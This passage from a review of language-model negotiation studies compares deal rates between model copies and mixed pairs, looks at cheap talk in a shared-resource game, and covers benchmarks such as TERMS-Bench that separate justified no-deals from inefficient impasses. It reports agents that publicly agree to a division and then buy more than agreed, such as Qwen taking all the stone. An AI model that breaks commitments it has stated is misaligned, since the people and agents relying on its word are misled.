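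Newer models in the same benchmark had little room for such an advantage. In negotiations over a single product, a DeepSeek-V3.2 buyer reached a deal with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller in 100% of games. With the same seller, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in 99.8% of games and GPT-5.1 in 99.6%. The models may still have opened with incompatible demands before reaching these deals.

### Cross-play in an older rental negotiation

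*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* provides a more complete comparison, though its models are now mainly of historical interest. Two agents, representing a landlord and a tenant, had up to ten rounds to agree on one or two issues, such as the rent and the length of the lease. Their interests conflicted on some issues and matched on others. Before each public message, an agent wrote a private note listing the terms it would accept. The main measure of agreement was whether the two agents' notes listed the same terms.

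The published averages seem to favour mixed pairs, but they don't give the different types of game the same weight in self-play and cross-play. The middle column below corrects for this by giving all six types equal weight, as the cross-play averages do:

| | With a copy, as published | With a copy, equal weights | With other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison (Google) | 19% | 24% | 43% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 61% | 68% | 50% |
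| Command (Cohere) | 36% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| **Average** | **38%** | **43%** | **46%** |

The correction reduces the apparent advantage of mixed pairs from eight percentage points to three, which is small given the margins of error. In the game closest to dividing a pie, where the two sides negotiated only the rent, copies agreed in 52% of negotiations on average and mixed pairs in 54%.

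The same study provides no evidence that models from the same developer agree more often. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the only mixed pair from one developer, agreed in 44% of the purely competitive games. The average over all ten mixed pairs was 48%, and Command and GPT-4 had the highest rate, 61%.

Results from other games also conflict. Cobben and colleagues found that copies did better overall but worse in Battle of the Sexes, and mixed pairs of models did better than copies in a game about a shared resource. In bargaining between buyers and sellers, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found no evidence that AI-mediated negotiations were more alike than human ones. Ballestero and colleagues point out that the buyers and sellers had different roles and conflicting interests, unlike the players in their own experiment.

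### Fit or ability?

A weak negotiator paired with a copy of itself has a weak partner. If a stronger partner can keep the negotiation moving toward a deal, a mixed pair may agree more often, even if the two models' ideas of a reasonable deal are no closer than those of two copies. This may be why chat-bison agreed much more often with other models than with itself in the rental negotiations.

A fairer test compares each mixed pair's agreement rate with the average of the two models' self-play rates. This removes differences in ability if each model changes a pair's agreement rate by a fixed amount, whoever its partner is. In the competitive rental games, Claude 2 agreed with its copy 74% of the time and chat-bison with its copy 24% of the time. Those rates average 49%, but the two models agreed with each other only 34% of the time. Command and GPT-4 agreed with each other 61% of the time,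 while their self-play rates averaged 40%.

Some pairs did worse than their separate records would suggest and others did better. These differences nearly cancelled out across all ten pairs, with an average midpoint of 45% and an actual rate of 48%. The individual comparisons are rough because the self-play rates, Command's in particular, had large margins of error.

Some failures in these studies had nothing to do with incompatible demands. In tests without a visible round number, GPT-4 agents would quickly get as close as $900 and $1,000 in rent, then move towards the middle in ever smaller steps without settling. Showing the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost half. In the camera negotiation above, the Gemini seller refused $450, claiming it was below cost, after initially saying it could accept anything above $400. The two sides later agreed on $480, but such a mistake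 could easily prevent a deal.

A pair with a higher deal rate can also divide the gains unequally. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) compares more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiation games. More capable agents increased the total gain but also took more of it from weaker ones. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in dividing items or allocating a public budget. If a strong model reaches more deals with a weak model than with a copy of itself, it may be because the weak model accepts bad terms.

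To separate fit from ability, an evaluator could pair models with similar scores on other tasks, or compare copies with mixed pairs at several levels of capability. The evaluator would also need to record opening demands and final payoffs, because a deal rate alone cannot show whether two models made compatible demands, one backed down, or they got confused.

### One model, different instructions

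A world with one dominant model would still contain many different negotiators if companies gave it different instructions. Oh and colleagues tested one such difference with a method called OG-Narrator. The method sets the buyer's offers in advance, raising them steadily from 50% to 100% of the budget over the negotiation, and the model puts them into words.

When this method set the buyer's offers, DeepSeek-V3.2's deal rate with its own copy fell from 100% to 12%. Under the same rule, GPT-5.1 buyers reached a deal with the DeepSeek seller 50% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 buyers 67%. DeepSeek sellers often left before the offers had risen far enough, and they did not stay longer when the buyer was a copy of the same model.

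Ballestero and colleagues define similarity as agreement between two combinations of a model and its input, so two copies with different prompts count as different players. Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games showed how much one model's demands can depend on the prompt. Two companies could therefore deploy the same model and still face a high risk of incompatible demands. Companies with different models could avoid that risk by giving both models the same rule for dividing the pie.

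## A shared-resource game with and without talk

Two companies don't need to agree on a rule beforehand if their agents can settle the division by talking. Many of the games so far didn't let players talk before naming their demands. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) compared language models with and without cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff.

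In the game, two agents buy from a shared pool of resources, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn particular amounts of these resources into points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases without seeing each other's. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, the round is void and both get zero.

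This is a Nash demand game with three resources to divide instead of one. The agents' combined demands must not exceed the supply of any resource, and neither agent knows what the other can do with each resource unless the other reveals it.

### Ten units of stone

In one scenario, agent A earns 9 points for every 3 stone. Agent B earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points for every 2 stone. Their other projects add little. Either agent could earn 27 points alone by buying 9 stone, but the pool holds only 10:

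| Stone for A | Stone for B | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

(B's 2 points in the second row come from gold.)

Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the highest total the two agents can earn together by the sum of what each could earn alone. Here that is 29/54, or 0.54. They used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a ratio of 1, both agents can earn their maximum at once. They may still have to agree on how, because an agent can have several equally good plans, and some may not fit with the other's.

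The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects, so an inability to work out the best division can't explain the failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models, played in six pairings. Three pairings matched a model with a copy of itself, and three matched different models. Each pairing played 120 games of four rounds, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. In half the games, one agent lost its memory after each round, as if it were a new partner. The projects changed every round in half the games.

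### How much talk helped

For pairs of copies, the share of rounds in which demand exceeded supply was:

| Conflict | Without talk | With talk | Share of clashes that talk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.5) | 78.2% | 30.5% | 61% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 67.0% | 18.8% | 72% |
| None (1.0) | 38.5% | 8.8% | 77% |

There were few games without talk, with only 192 rounds at each level of conflict. If the rounds were independent, the 78% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because rounds from the same game are not independent. The effect of talk is still much larger than 6 points. But no mixed pairs played without talk, so the experiment doesn't show how much talk helped them.

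Under high conflict, talk raised the agents' combined points from 18% to 63% of the best possible total. Nearly all of this gain came from fewer void rounds. In the rounds that counted, pairs earned about 83% of the best total without talk and 91% with it.

Seeing each other's past purchases was a poor substitute for talk. After each round, agents that could not talk learned what the other had bought, but under high conflict, those that kept the same partner still clashed in 76% of rounds.

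Purchases were final, so the 30% is also an impasse rate, measured after both sides had a chance to give way in conversation. The two sides' opening positions may have conflicted much more often, but Yao and colleagues do not report that rate.

The paper also cites the fact that 83% of the rounds after a clash earned points as a sign that agents learn from clashes. This is weak evidence, because about 84% of all rounds avoided a clash.

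### Mixed pairs

Every pairing in this table could talk. The figures are the share of rounds in which demand exceeded supply, and each one comes from 40 games:

| Pair | High conflict | Moderate | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with its copy | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with its copy | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 with its copy | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
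| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

At all three levels of conflict, every mixed pair clashed less often than its two models did on average in self-play. The difference was largest under high conflict for Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, which clashed in 10.6% of rounds when paired with each other, compared with an average of 26.4% in self-play.

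This pair may have benefited from a difference in how readily each model yields, like the bold and mild models in the previous section. When the other side proposed a specific division, Sonnet accepted 44% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 21%. But Qwen also accepted less often than Sonnet, at 32%, and their pairing clashed about as often as two copies of Sonnet did.

Mixed pairs were not better at finding the best division. Under high conflict, they reached the highest possible total in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 33% for copies.

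### Agreements that agents do not keep

In one game with the stone projects above, Qwen proposed to take 6 stone and leave 4 for Sonnet. Sonnet agreed and submitted its purchase. Qwen then found that 10 stone would earn it 27 points, said it would take all 10, and told Sonnet to use wood and "the remaining stone". Together they had requested 14 stone, so both scored zero.

Qwen would have earned 18 points by keeping to its own proposal. When an agreement uses up the whole supply, an agent that expects its partner to keep the agreement gains nothing by taking more. Breaking the agreement is therefore a mistake, unless the agent has reason to think its partner will take less than agreed.

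In another game, an agent proposed 8 wood for itself and 2 for GPT-5 Mini, which accepted. When it was time to buy, the agent recalculated its best purchase from scratch. Its private notes mentioned the stone that GPT-5 Mini would take but not the 2 wood, and it bought all 10 wood.

Yao and colleagues used language models to label what happened in each round. By these labels, an agent broke a public commitment in 42% of the rounds that ended in a clash and in 7% of those that reached the best total. The 42% is approximate because the label also covers loose statements, such as leaning towards stone, and they checked the labels against human judgement for only 40 rounds.

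Open confrontation was rare, with threatening language labeled in only 4% of the rounds that ended in a clash. "Firm", as used here, poorly describes an agent that gives way in conversation and then buys something else. An evaluator who judged such agents only by their messages would underestimate how often they clash.

### Early proposals and equal splits

Two other habits mainly lowered the agents' scores without causing clashes. The first is anchoring, or staying close to an early proposal. When the projects stayed the same, pairs almost never repeated their purchases after a clash, but they repeated them 29% of the time after a round that avoided a clash and still fell short of the best total. That rate was 41% when both agents remembered the earlier rounds and 16% when one did not.

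Agents also proposed divisions, typically in the first message, before they knew what the other side needed. In the first round of games with fixed projects, the other side followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and in two fifths of those cases the total fell short of the best possible. Accepting a first proposal does at least make the demands compatible.

The second habit is splitting a resource equally, which happened in 12.5% of rounds. In the stone scenario, a split of 5 and 5 yields 22 points, while 6 and 4 yields 27. One recorded pair argued over who should get 6 stone and then settled on 5 each. About half of the rounds with an equal split fell short of the best total, as did 48% of all rounds, so it isn't clear that equal splits did worse than other divisions.

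The highest total is also a harsh standard under high conflict. In the stone scenario, the split that reaches it gives one agent 27 points and the other 2. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, so the agent offered 2 has good reason to refuse.

The agents could have solved this by taking turns, which would have earned each an average of 14.5 points per round. But in games with fixed projects, the higher earner changed in only 16% of consecutive rounds, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in just 2% of games.

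### Showing both sides everything

Yao and colleagues repeated the games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini with both sides' projects in the instructions, to find out how much of the problem was due to missing information. They describe this pair as the weakest mixed pair under high conflict, although their results show that Qwen and Sonnet did worse.

| | Private projects | Visible projects |
|---|---|---|
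| **Rounds with a clash** | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| **Points earned, as a share of the best total** | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| **Rounds that reached the best total** | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| **Rounds with a wasteful equal split** | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| **Poor divisions repeated in the next round** | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| **Rounds with a broken commitment** | 14.8% | 13.8% |

About a third of the clashes disappeared. With 480 rounds in each condition, that difference is only about two standard errors, even if the rounds are independent. The improvement was largest under high conflict with a steady partner, where the clash rate fell from 11.2% to 3.8%. When one agent lost its memory between rounds, the rate fell only from 22.5% to 18.8%.

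Agents with full information rarely misunderstood each other's needs, but they broke commitments about as often as before and repeated poor divisions twice as often. So better information can prevent some clashes, but it doesn't make agents keep their commitments.

A simpler change had a similar effect on another pair, Qwen and Sonnet. In 20 high-conflict games, an instruction to begin each round by sharing project details reduced clashes from 28.7% to 17.5%. An instruction to reason about the other side's goals did not help, and the pair reached the best total less often with it.

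In Roth's experiments, knowing both prizes could make agreement harder, because it gave players a second way to define an equal division. In this game, a negotiator who knows the other side's projects can also see which resources that side can spare. When negotiators divide a single resource, neither side has anything to spare, so the benefit of transparency may not carry over to that case.

### Why both sides announce a high demand

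In theory, a player's message about their own demand can be believable even though it isn't binding. Suppose two players, A and B, can each ask for 60 or 40 tokens, and only A can speak. If A announces 60 and B believes it, B does best to ask for 40, and A then does best to ask for 60 as announced. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Charness applies this idea to Battle of the Sexes, where the only player who can speak has no reason to deceive the other.

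The difficulty arises when both sides can speak. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models players who announce their intentions before a game like Battle of the Sexes. They act on their announcements if these form an equilibrium and otherwise play as if nobody had spoken.

The same rule applies to the choice between 60 and 40. Without talk, each player averages 40 tokens in the randomised equilibrium described at the start. A player who announces 40 therefore averages 40 whatever the other announces. A player who announces 60 gets 60 if the other announces 40, and averages 40 if the other also announces 60. Players can gain 20 tokens and lose nothing by announcing 60, so both do. They then learn nothing from each other's announcements, and the incompatibility rate stays at 11%.

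Talk can work if the players may also announce 50. If both do, each gets 50, and a player who announces 60 instead goes back to averaging 40. So whether talk helps depends on whether both sides recognise the same division as a reasonable compromise, and two agents with different fairness norms may not.

In Battle of the Sexes, no single choice is an equal compromise. Let a match pay 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Without talk, each player in the randomised equilibrium holds out for their favourite three times in four. They match 37.5% of the time and average 150 points. Now add one round of simultaneous announcements, and let r be the chance that a player announces their own favourite. For a player to be willing to announce either option, both must earn the same:

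600(1 − r) + 150r = 200r + 150(1 − r).

This gives r = 0.9. Players hold out more often in their announcements than in the game, because incompatible announcements still leave them a chance to match. Their announcements are compatible 18% of the time, which raises the overall matching rate to 49%. Further rounds of announcements raise it towards 50% but no higher. Farrell concludes that cheap talk cannot produce complete coordination when players have even a small conflict of interest, and that the analysis also applies to bargaining in which both sides know the stakes.

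When the stakes are private, each side may also exaggerate its needs. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. She would always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. An agent competing for stone also benefits if its partner believes it needs a lot. Agents with compatible projects have less reason to exaggerate. This fits the finding that talk removed 77% of clashes when there was no conflict and 61% when conflict was high, though broken commitments may explain part of the difference.

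### What people do with the same chance

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let people announce their intended choice before playing. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, gives the matching rates in this and related experiments by the same researchers:

| Who could announce a choice | Players matched |
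|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

In *Communication in Games*, Agranov puts the rate without talk at 48%. The players did somewhat better than the calculation above predicts, but the pattern is the same. Talk helped much more when only one side could speak.

Being the only player who can send a message is also a large advantage. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993) is the earlier experiment with payoffs of 600 and 200 points. Isoni and colleagues report that a non-binding message from the row player alone raised the share of its games ending in that player's favour from 19% to 96%. The randomised equilibrium predicts a share of 19%. The silent player gained too, because getting 200 points in nearly every game is better than averaging 150.

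A demand game with only two possible demands is closer to Chicken, in which each player is tempted to hold out but the worst outcome follows if both do. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with Chicken, according to Agranov, a message from one player raised the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium only from 48% to 53%. The total payoff in that game was highest when both players gave way, so some players may have aimed for that instead. The 96% is therefore a doubtful guide to how well one-way messages would work in other conflicts.

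People also lie less than the theory suggests. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (2025), Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues found that about 80% of players told the truth about their private information before playing a version of Battle of the Sexes. Agranov describes another experiment with private information, in which players tended to exaggerate but free conversation still raised the matching rate to 85%. Language models may also gain more from talk than a theory of purely self-interested speakers implies.

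An outside suggestion can work as well as a message from one player, if it seems fair. In an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues that Crawford reviews, players received a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. They coordinated 98% of the time when the suggested outcome was equal and efficient, compared with 40% without a suggestion. The rate was 16% when the suggested outcome was unfair.

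*The role of strategic uncertainty in games* (Feltovich and Swierzbinski, 2011) is the most direct human comparison for demand games. Participants played a Nash demand game in which one side could take an outside option instead of making a demand. In a second version, players could chat first, and in a third, they could also propose and accept binding contracts. Chat made outcomes more efficient, with fewer players opting out and fewer asking for too little. Contracts improved outcomes further.

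Feltovich and Swierzbinski distinguish uncertainty about coordination, which chat reduces, from uncertainty about the other side's rationality, which contracts reduce. Qwen's purchase of all 10 stone is an example of the second problem, because the two agents had agreed on a division but nothing made Qwen carry it out.

A contract that automatically submitted the agreed purchases would have prevented that clash. If the broken-commitment labels are accurate, such contracts could have directly prevented at most about two in five of the clashes in Yao and colleagues' games. They would have to take effect only after both sides had accepted the same division, because announcements that bound each side separately would recreate the problem of Schelling's crossed letters.

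## Bargaining tests that separate bad impasses from justified ones

A contract can only enforce a deal that both sides want, and sometimes no such deal exists. If a seller needs at least $60 for an item and the buyer will pay at most $40, they should part without trading, which is a warranted no-deal. If the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $60, a failure to agree would be an inefficient impasse. A raw no-deal rate counts both outcomes together, which can make good negotiators look bad.

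### Sealed offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each side knows its own figure but only the range of the other's.

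In one equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of the cost, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of the value. A buyer who values the item at $60 therefore offers $48.33. Offering a dollar more would win extra sales worth about 17.5 cents on average, but it would also raise the price by 50 cents in the 35% of meetings that already end in a sale, which also costs 17.5 cents on average. The seller has a similar reason to overstate the cost.

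With these strategies, the two sides trade only if the value exceeds the cost by more than $25:

| Buyer's value minus seller's cost | Share of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0 | 50% | Warranted no-deal |
| $0 to $25 | 22% | Inefficient impasse |
| Above $25 | 28% | Deal |

72% of meetings end without a deal, even though each side is responding as well as it can to the other. About seven in ten of these impasses are justified. The deals missed in the rest are mostly small, worth about $12 on average, compared with $50 for the deals that happen. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) calculates that the two sides still realise 84% of the possible gains.

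### Why private information makes some waste unavoidable

Better rules can't eliminate the 22%. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a theorem about a buyer and a seller whose private values are independent. Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a deal whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, and only then. The theorem assumes that both sides act in their own interest, that either can refuse to take part, and that no outsider adds money.

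Getting honest reports from both sides can require an outside subsidy. A buyer has no reason to understate their value if the price they pay doesn't depend on what they report. One procedure with this property charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. With a cost of $40 and a value of $60, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so each gains $20. But the trade creates only $20, so an outsider has to add the other $20. In the $0–$100 example, this subsidy averages $16.67 per meeting, which equals the average gain from perfect trading. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

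They also show that, without a subsidy, the gain in completed deals must average at least $50, whatever the rules. A procedure therefore completes the most deals by including the most valuable ones first, then adding smaller ones until the average falls to $50. That happens when the smallest gain included is $25. The sealed-offer game completes exactly the deals that gain $25 or more, so no other procedure can reduce the 22% without a subsidy.

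The sealed-offer equilibrium depends on firmness. When a deal worth less than $25 fails, both sides can tell from the offers that they would have gained from trading, but they must still walk away. Ausubel and colleagues point out that this requires a commitment the traders would like to break. If they expected to reopen the talks, they would choose different opening offers. In longer negotiations, some of the waste can come from delay instead of lost deals, but the theorem still rules out full efficiency if both sides discount the future at the same rate.

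The theorem has limits. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is never above $40 and the buyer's value is never below $60, a fixed price of $50 always works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either $1 or $4 and a buyer whose value is either $0 or $3. A price of $2 then produces a deal exactly when one is worthwhile.

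### TERMS-Bench

An evaluator needs to know both sides' limits to tell a justified no-deal from an inefficient impasse. Explaining an impasse also requires knowing how the other side would have responded to different offers, which is hard when that side is a language model. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one side with a program. Its test, TERMS-Bench, is the source of the rigidity indicator described earlier.

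The program negotiates a price as buyer or seller. Its hidden type consists of its limit (the worst price it can accept), its urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It is more likely to accept when the offer is better for it or the deadline is closer, but it never accepts a price beyond its limit. If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer closer to that limit. It can walk away only if the agent's current offer is beyond the limit. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them.

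Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Each played 1,800 negotiations, and in 600 of these the two limits left no price that both sides could accept. A perfect negotiator would therefore end a third of all negotiations without a deal. The overall no-deal rates below follow from the published results:

| Agent | No deal, all negotiations | No deal when one was possible | Agent's share of the possible gain |
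|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 0.7% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37% | 4.9% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 0.8% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 33% | 0.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 47.8% | 19% |
| Rule that concedes 30% per offer | 33% | 0.1% | 39% |

(The last column counts failed negotiations as zero. The rule gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.)

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible. In the 600 hopeless negotiations, Qwen3.6-Plus made the only mistaken deal. The models differed mainly in how much of the gain they kept. Of the 13 models, GLM-5.1 had the second-highest share but the second-lowest deal rate, while Doubao had the highest deal rate but the second-lowest share.

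In a negotiation over a single price, whatever Doubao gives up by accepting a low share goes to the other side, but when GLM misses a deal, neither side gets anything. A developer who compared only the agents' earnings would prefer GLM, even though it destroyed far more of the joint gain.

The high deal rates are weak evidence of what would happen if two firm agents met, because the program keeps conceding. Even a rule that conceded only 1% of the remaining distance with each offer reached a deal in 92% of the possible cases.

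### How the design traces a failure to the agent

All the models faced the same 1,800 scenarios, with the same hidden types and random draws for the program. So if one model fails where another succeeds, a harder opponent is not the reason. The evaluator could not rule out that explanation if the opponent were another language model.

To find out why an agent does badly, Zhang and colleagues replay the negotiations with different information. In the first version, the agent plays as usual. In the second, they give it the correct probability of each hidden type, given what has happened so far. In the third, they tell it the true type. The benchmark is an optimal policy calculated with full knowledge of how the program works, and the best models earned about 77% of what this policy would.

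The improvement from the first version to the second measures the earnings lost to poor inference, and the further improvement in the third measures those lost to the remaining uncertainty. The rest of the gap to the benchmark comes from the agent's failure to act well on what it knows. For Claude Opus 4.6, poor inference made up 18% of the gap, remaining uncertainty 53%, and failure to act well 29%. For GPT-4o-mini, failure to act well made up 98%, so the model would have kept doing badly even if the program had revealed its limit.

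In some versions, the program's messages gave useful hints about its stance. All 13 models earned less with these hints than without them, by 1 to 6 percentage points of the possible gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models concede too much to a friendly counterpart and respond badly to pressure. The frontier models' estimates of the program's type were also no more accurate after ten rounds than at the start.

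### Deals that should not have happened

The opposite mistake is to accept a deal that is worse than none. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, agents traded goods with known costs and resale values. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet about a third of its deals lost money. Making it less firm would have reduced the walkaways but could have led it to accept more losing deals. Claude Opus 4.6 and the best simple rule walked away equally often in the same scenarios, but Claude earned $68,592 and the rule earned $48,776.

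Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same mistake among models with a very high deal rate. They ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between language models, in which only the buyer knew the level of demand. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of them. But in 19.2% of the negotiations between models from the weakest tier, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations between mid-tier models and in none between the strongest. A developer trying to maximise the deal rate would have had no warning of these losses.

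The models were also slow, taking almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. This delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, depending on the penalty Liang and Xu assumed for waiting.

### Walking away whether or not a deal exists

*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) tested whether agents from different companies could save money by agreeing on a shorter notation for their messages. The agents negotiated a software purchase with five terms, including the price and the number of users. Lee listed all 1,440 possible contracts and checked which ones both sides could accept. In a third of the planned negotiations, no contract was acceptable to both sides, so ending without a deal was the correct result.

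The main comparison paired GPT-5.4 Nano with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning turned off:

| Notation | Deal | Impasse | Ran out of turns | Impasse when a deal was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 55% | 44% | 51% |
| Agents agreed on a notation | 7% | 79% | 15% | 78% |
| Lee supplied a notation | 0% | 82% | 18% | 81% |

When the agents chose their own notation, 106 of the 135 negotiations ended in impasse. By Lee's rule, 36 of those impasses were correct and 70 were failures. The agents reached an impasse in 80% of the hopeless cases and 78% of the cases where a deal was possible, so whether they walked away barely depended on whether a deal existed. A test using only hopeless cases would have made them look good at judging when to leave.

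The impasse rate also understates how often negotiations in English failed. They ended in impasse less often, but many ran out of turns, and only one in 118 produced a deal. A timeout is as much a failure as an explicit refusal if the two sides could have agreed. The agents' own notation cut the average cost by almost half, but mainly because the talks broke down sooner.

### Justified vetoes of the wrong offer

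Failing to reach a deal can be inefficient even if every refusal was sensible. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of the language model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. Unless everyone voted yes, each group got a fallback payoff.

In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third groups. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative controlled the offer and instead proposed a plan worth 77, 33 and 71. This would have given the second group nine points less than the fallback, so its representative voted no and everyone got the fallback.

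In the final experiment, the representatives voted on 120 offers. They approved all 37 that benefited every group. Under each of the other 83, one group would have lost points, and its representative rejected the offer. A plan that benefited every group was always available, and the representative at risk had asked for one in every game. An evaluator who looked only at the votes would count 83 justified refusals, although all 83 games ended in an inefficient impasse.

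The failures to agree came from poor proposals. When the proposer saw how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. That is still no better than choosing a plan at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules in games where three groups had conflicting interests. Majority voting had the higher deal rate, passing 15 of 24 offers, but every one of those deals harmed one group. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

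### When the set-up produces the impasse

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) studied language models that stand in for people in policy simulations. Five agents, including a government authority, negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. The authority would decide any issues still open at the end.

Three models with reasoning turned on reached no agreement in any of 135 runs, and four models with reasoning off reached agreement in one of 180. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.2 answered every turn with a counterproposal in every scenario. In an electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 softened its position in 93% of runs, but some party always rejected a central demand at the end.

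Agreement was possible under these rules. When each agent kept private notes on past concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. A ready-made summary of each side's concessions didn't help, and neither did extra room to write or notes on other subjects. Simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs.

The 100% no-deal rate is therefore poor evidence that these models are firm. In the haggling test by Oh and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 reached a deal with a copy of itself in every game over a single product. In Andric's simulation, an agent could always justify one more counterproposal, and the rules set no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority. The scoring was also strict, counting an outcome as a compromise only if at least two parties kept conceding near the end.

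Andric did not assign numerical payoffs to the outcomes, so nobody can tell which of these impasses were justified. Some parties may have preferred the authority's decision to any available compromise. The experiment shows that an evaluator should test the same models with different notes, deadlines and fallback rules before attributing an impasse to the models.

### A pie that only one side can see

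People also fail to agree when one side has private information, even if a deal is always possible. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019), 110 people divided pies worth between $1 and $6. One player knew the size of the pie, and the other knew only that all six sizes were equally likely. They had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment by moving their offers on a screen. If they failed, both got nothing.

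| Pie | Deals, observed | Deals, if players always split equally | Deals, if players put efficiency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 29% | 40% |
| $2 | 48% | 43% | 60% |
| $3 | 54% | 57% | 80% |
| $4 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| $5 | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | **61%** | **64%** | **80%** |

The last two columns are theoretical predictions. Both include failures at smaller pies, because otherwise the informed player would always claim that the pie was small. Suppose that every deal splits the claimed pie equally. With a $6 pie, the informed player keeps $3 by telling the truth. By claiming that it is $5, they would pay only $2.50 and keep $3.50. If a claim of $5 leads to a deal only six times in seven, lying also earns $3 on average, so the informed player gains nothing by it.

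By the definition used here, all the failures in this experiment were inefficient, since every pie was worth sharing. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that they were unavoidable. Both players knew that the pie was at least $1, so a fixed payment of slightly less than $1 to the uninformed player would have allowed a deal every time. But that player would have received less than a third of the average pie. In the equilibrium that puts efficiency first, the uninformed player gets $1.33 on average, although one round in five fails. The players can't have both an equal split and a certain deal at every pie size.

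Failed deals cost the two players an average of $1.13 per round, more than either the equal-split equilibrium (about $0.83) or the other equilibrium (about $0.33) predicts. Neither equilibrium allows any failures with a $6 pie, but 19% of those rounds ended without a deal. The short time limit may explain some of the excess, since more than half of the deals came in the last two seconds.

Talking may reduce such losses. Camerer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which both sides had private information. People who could talk freely disagreed less often than theory predicts, but when each side could make only one offer, the theory's main predictions held surprisingly well.

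### A rule for sorting outcomes

To sort a negotiation, an evaluator first checks whether any available deal was better for both sides than no deal:

| | The talks ended in a deal | The talks ended without a deal |
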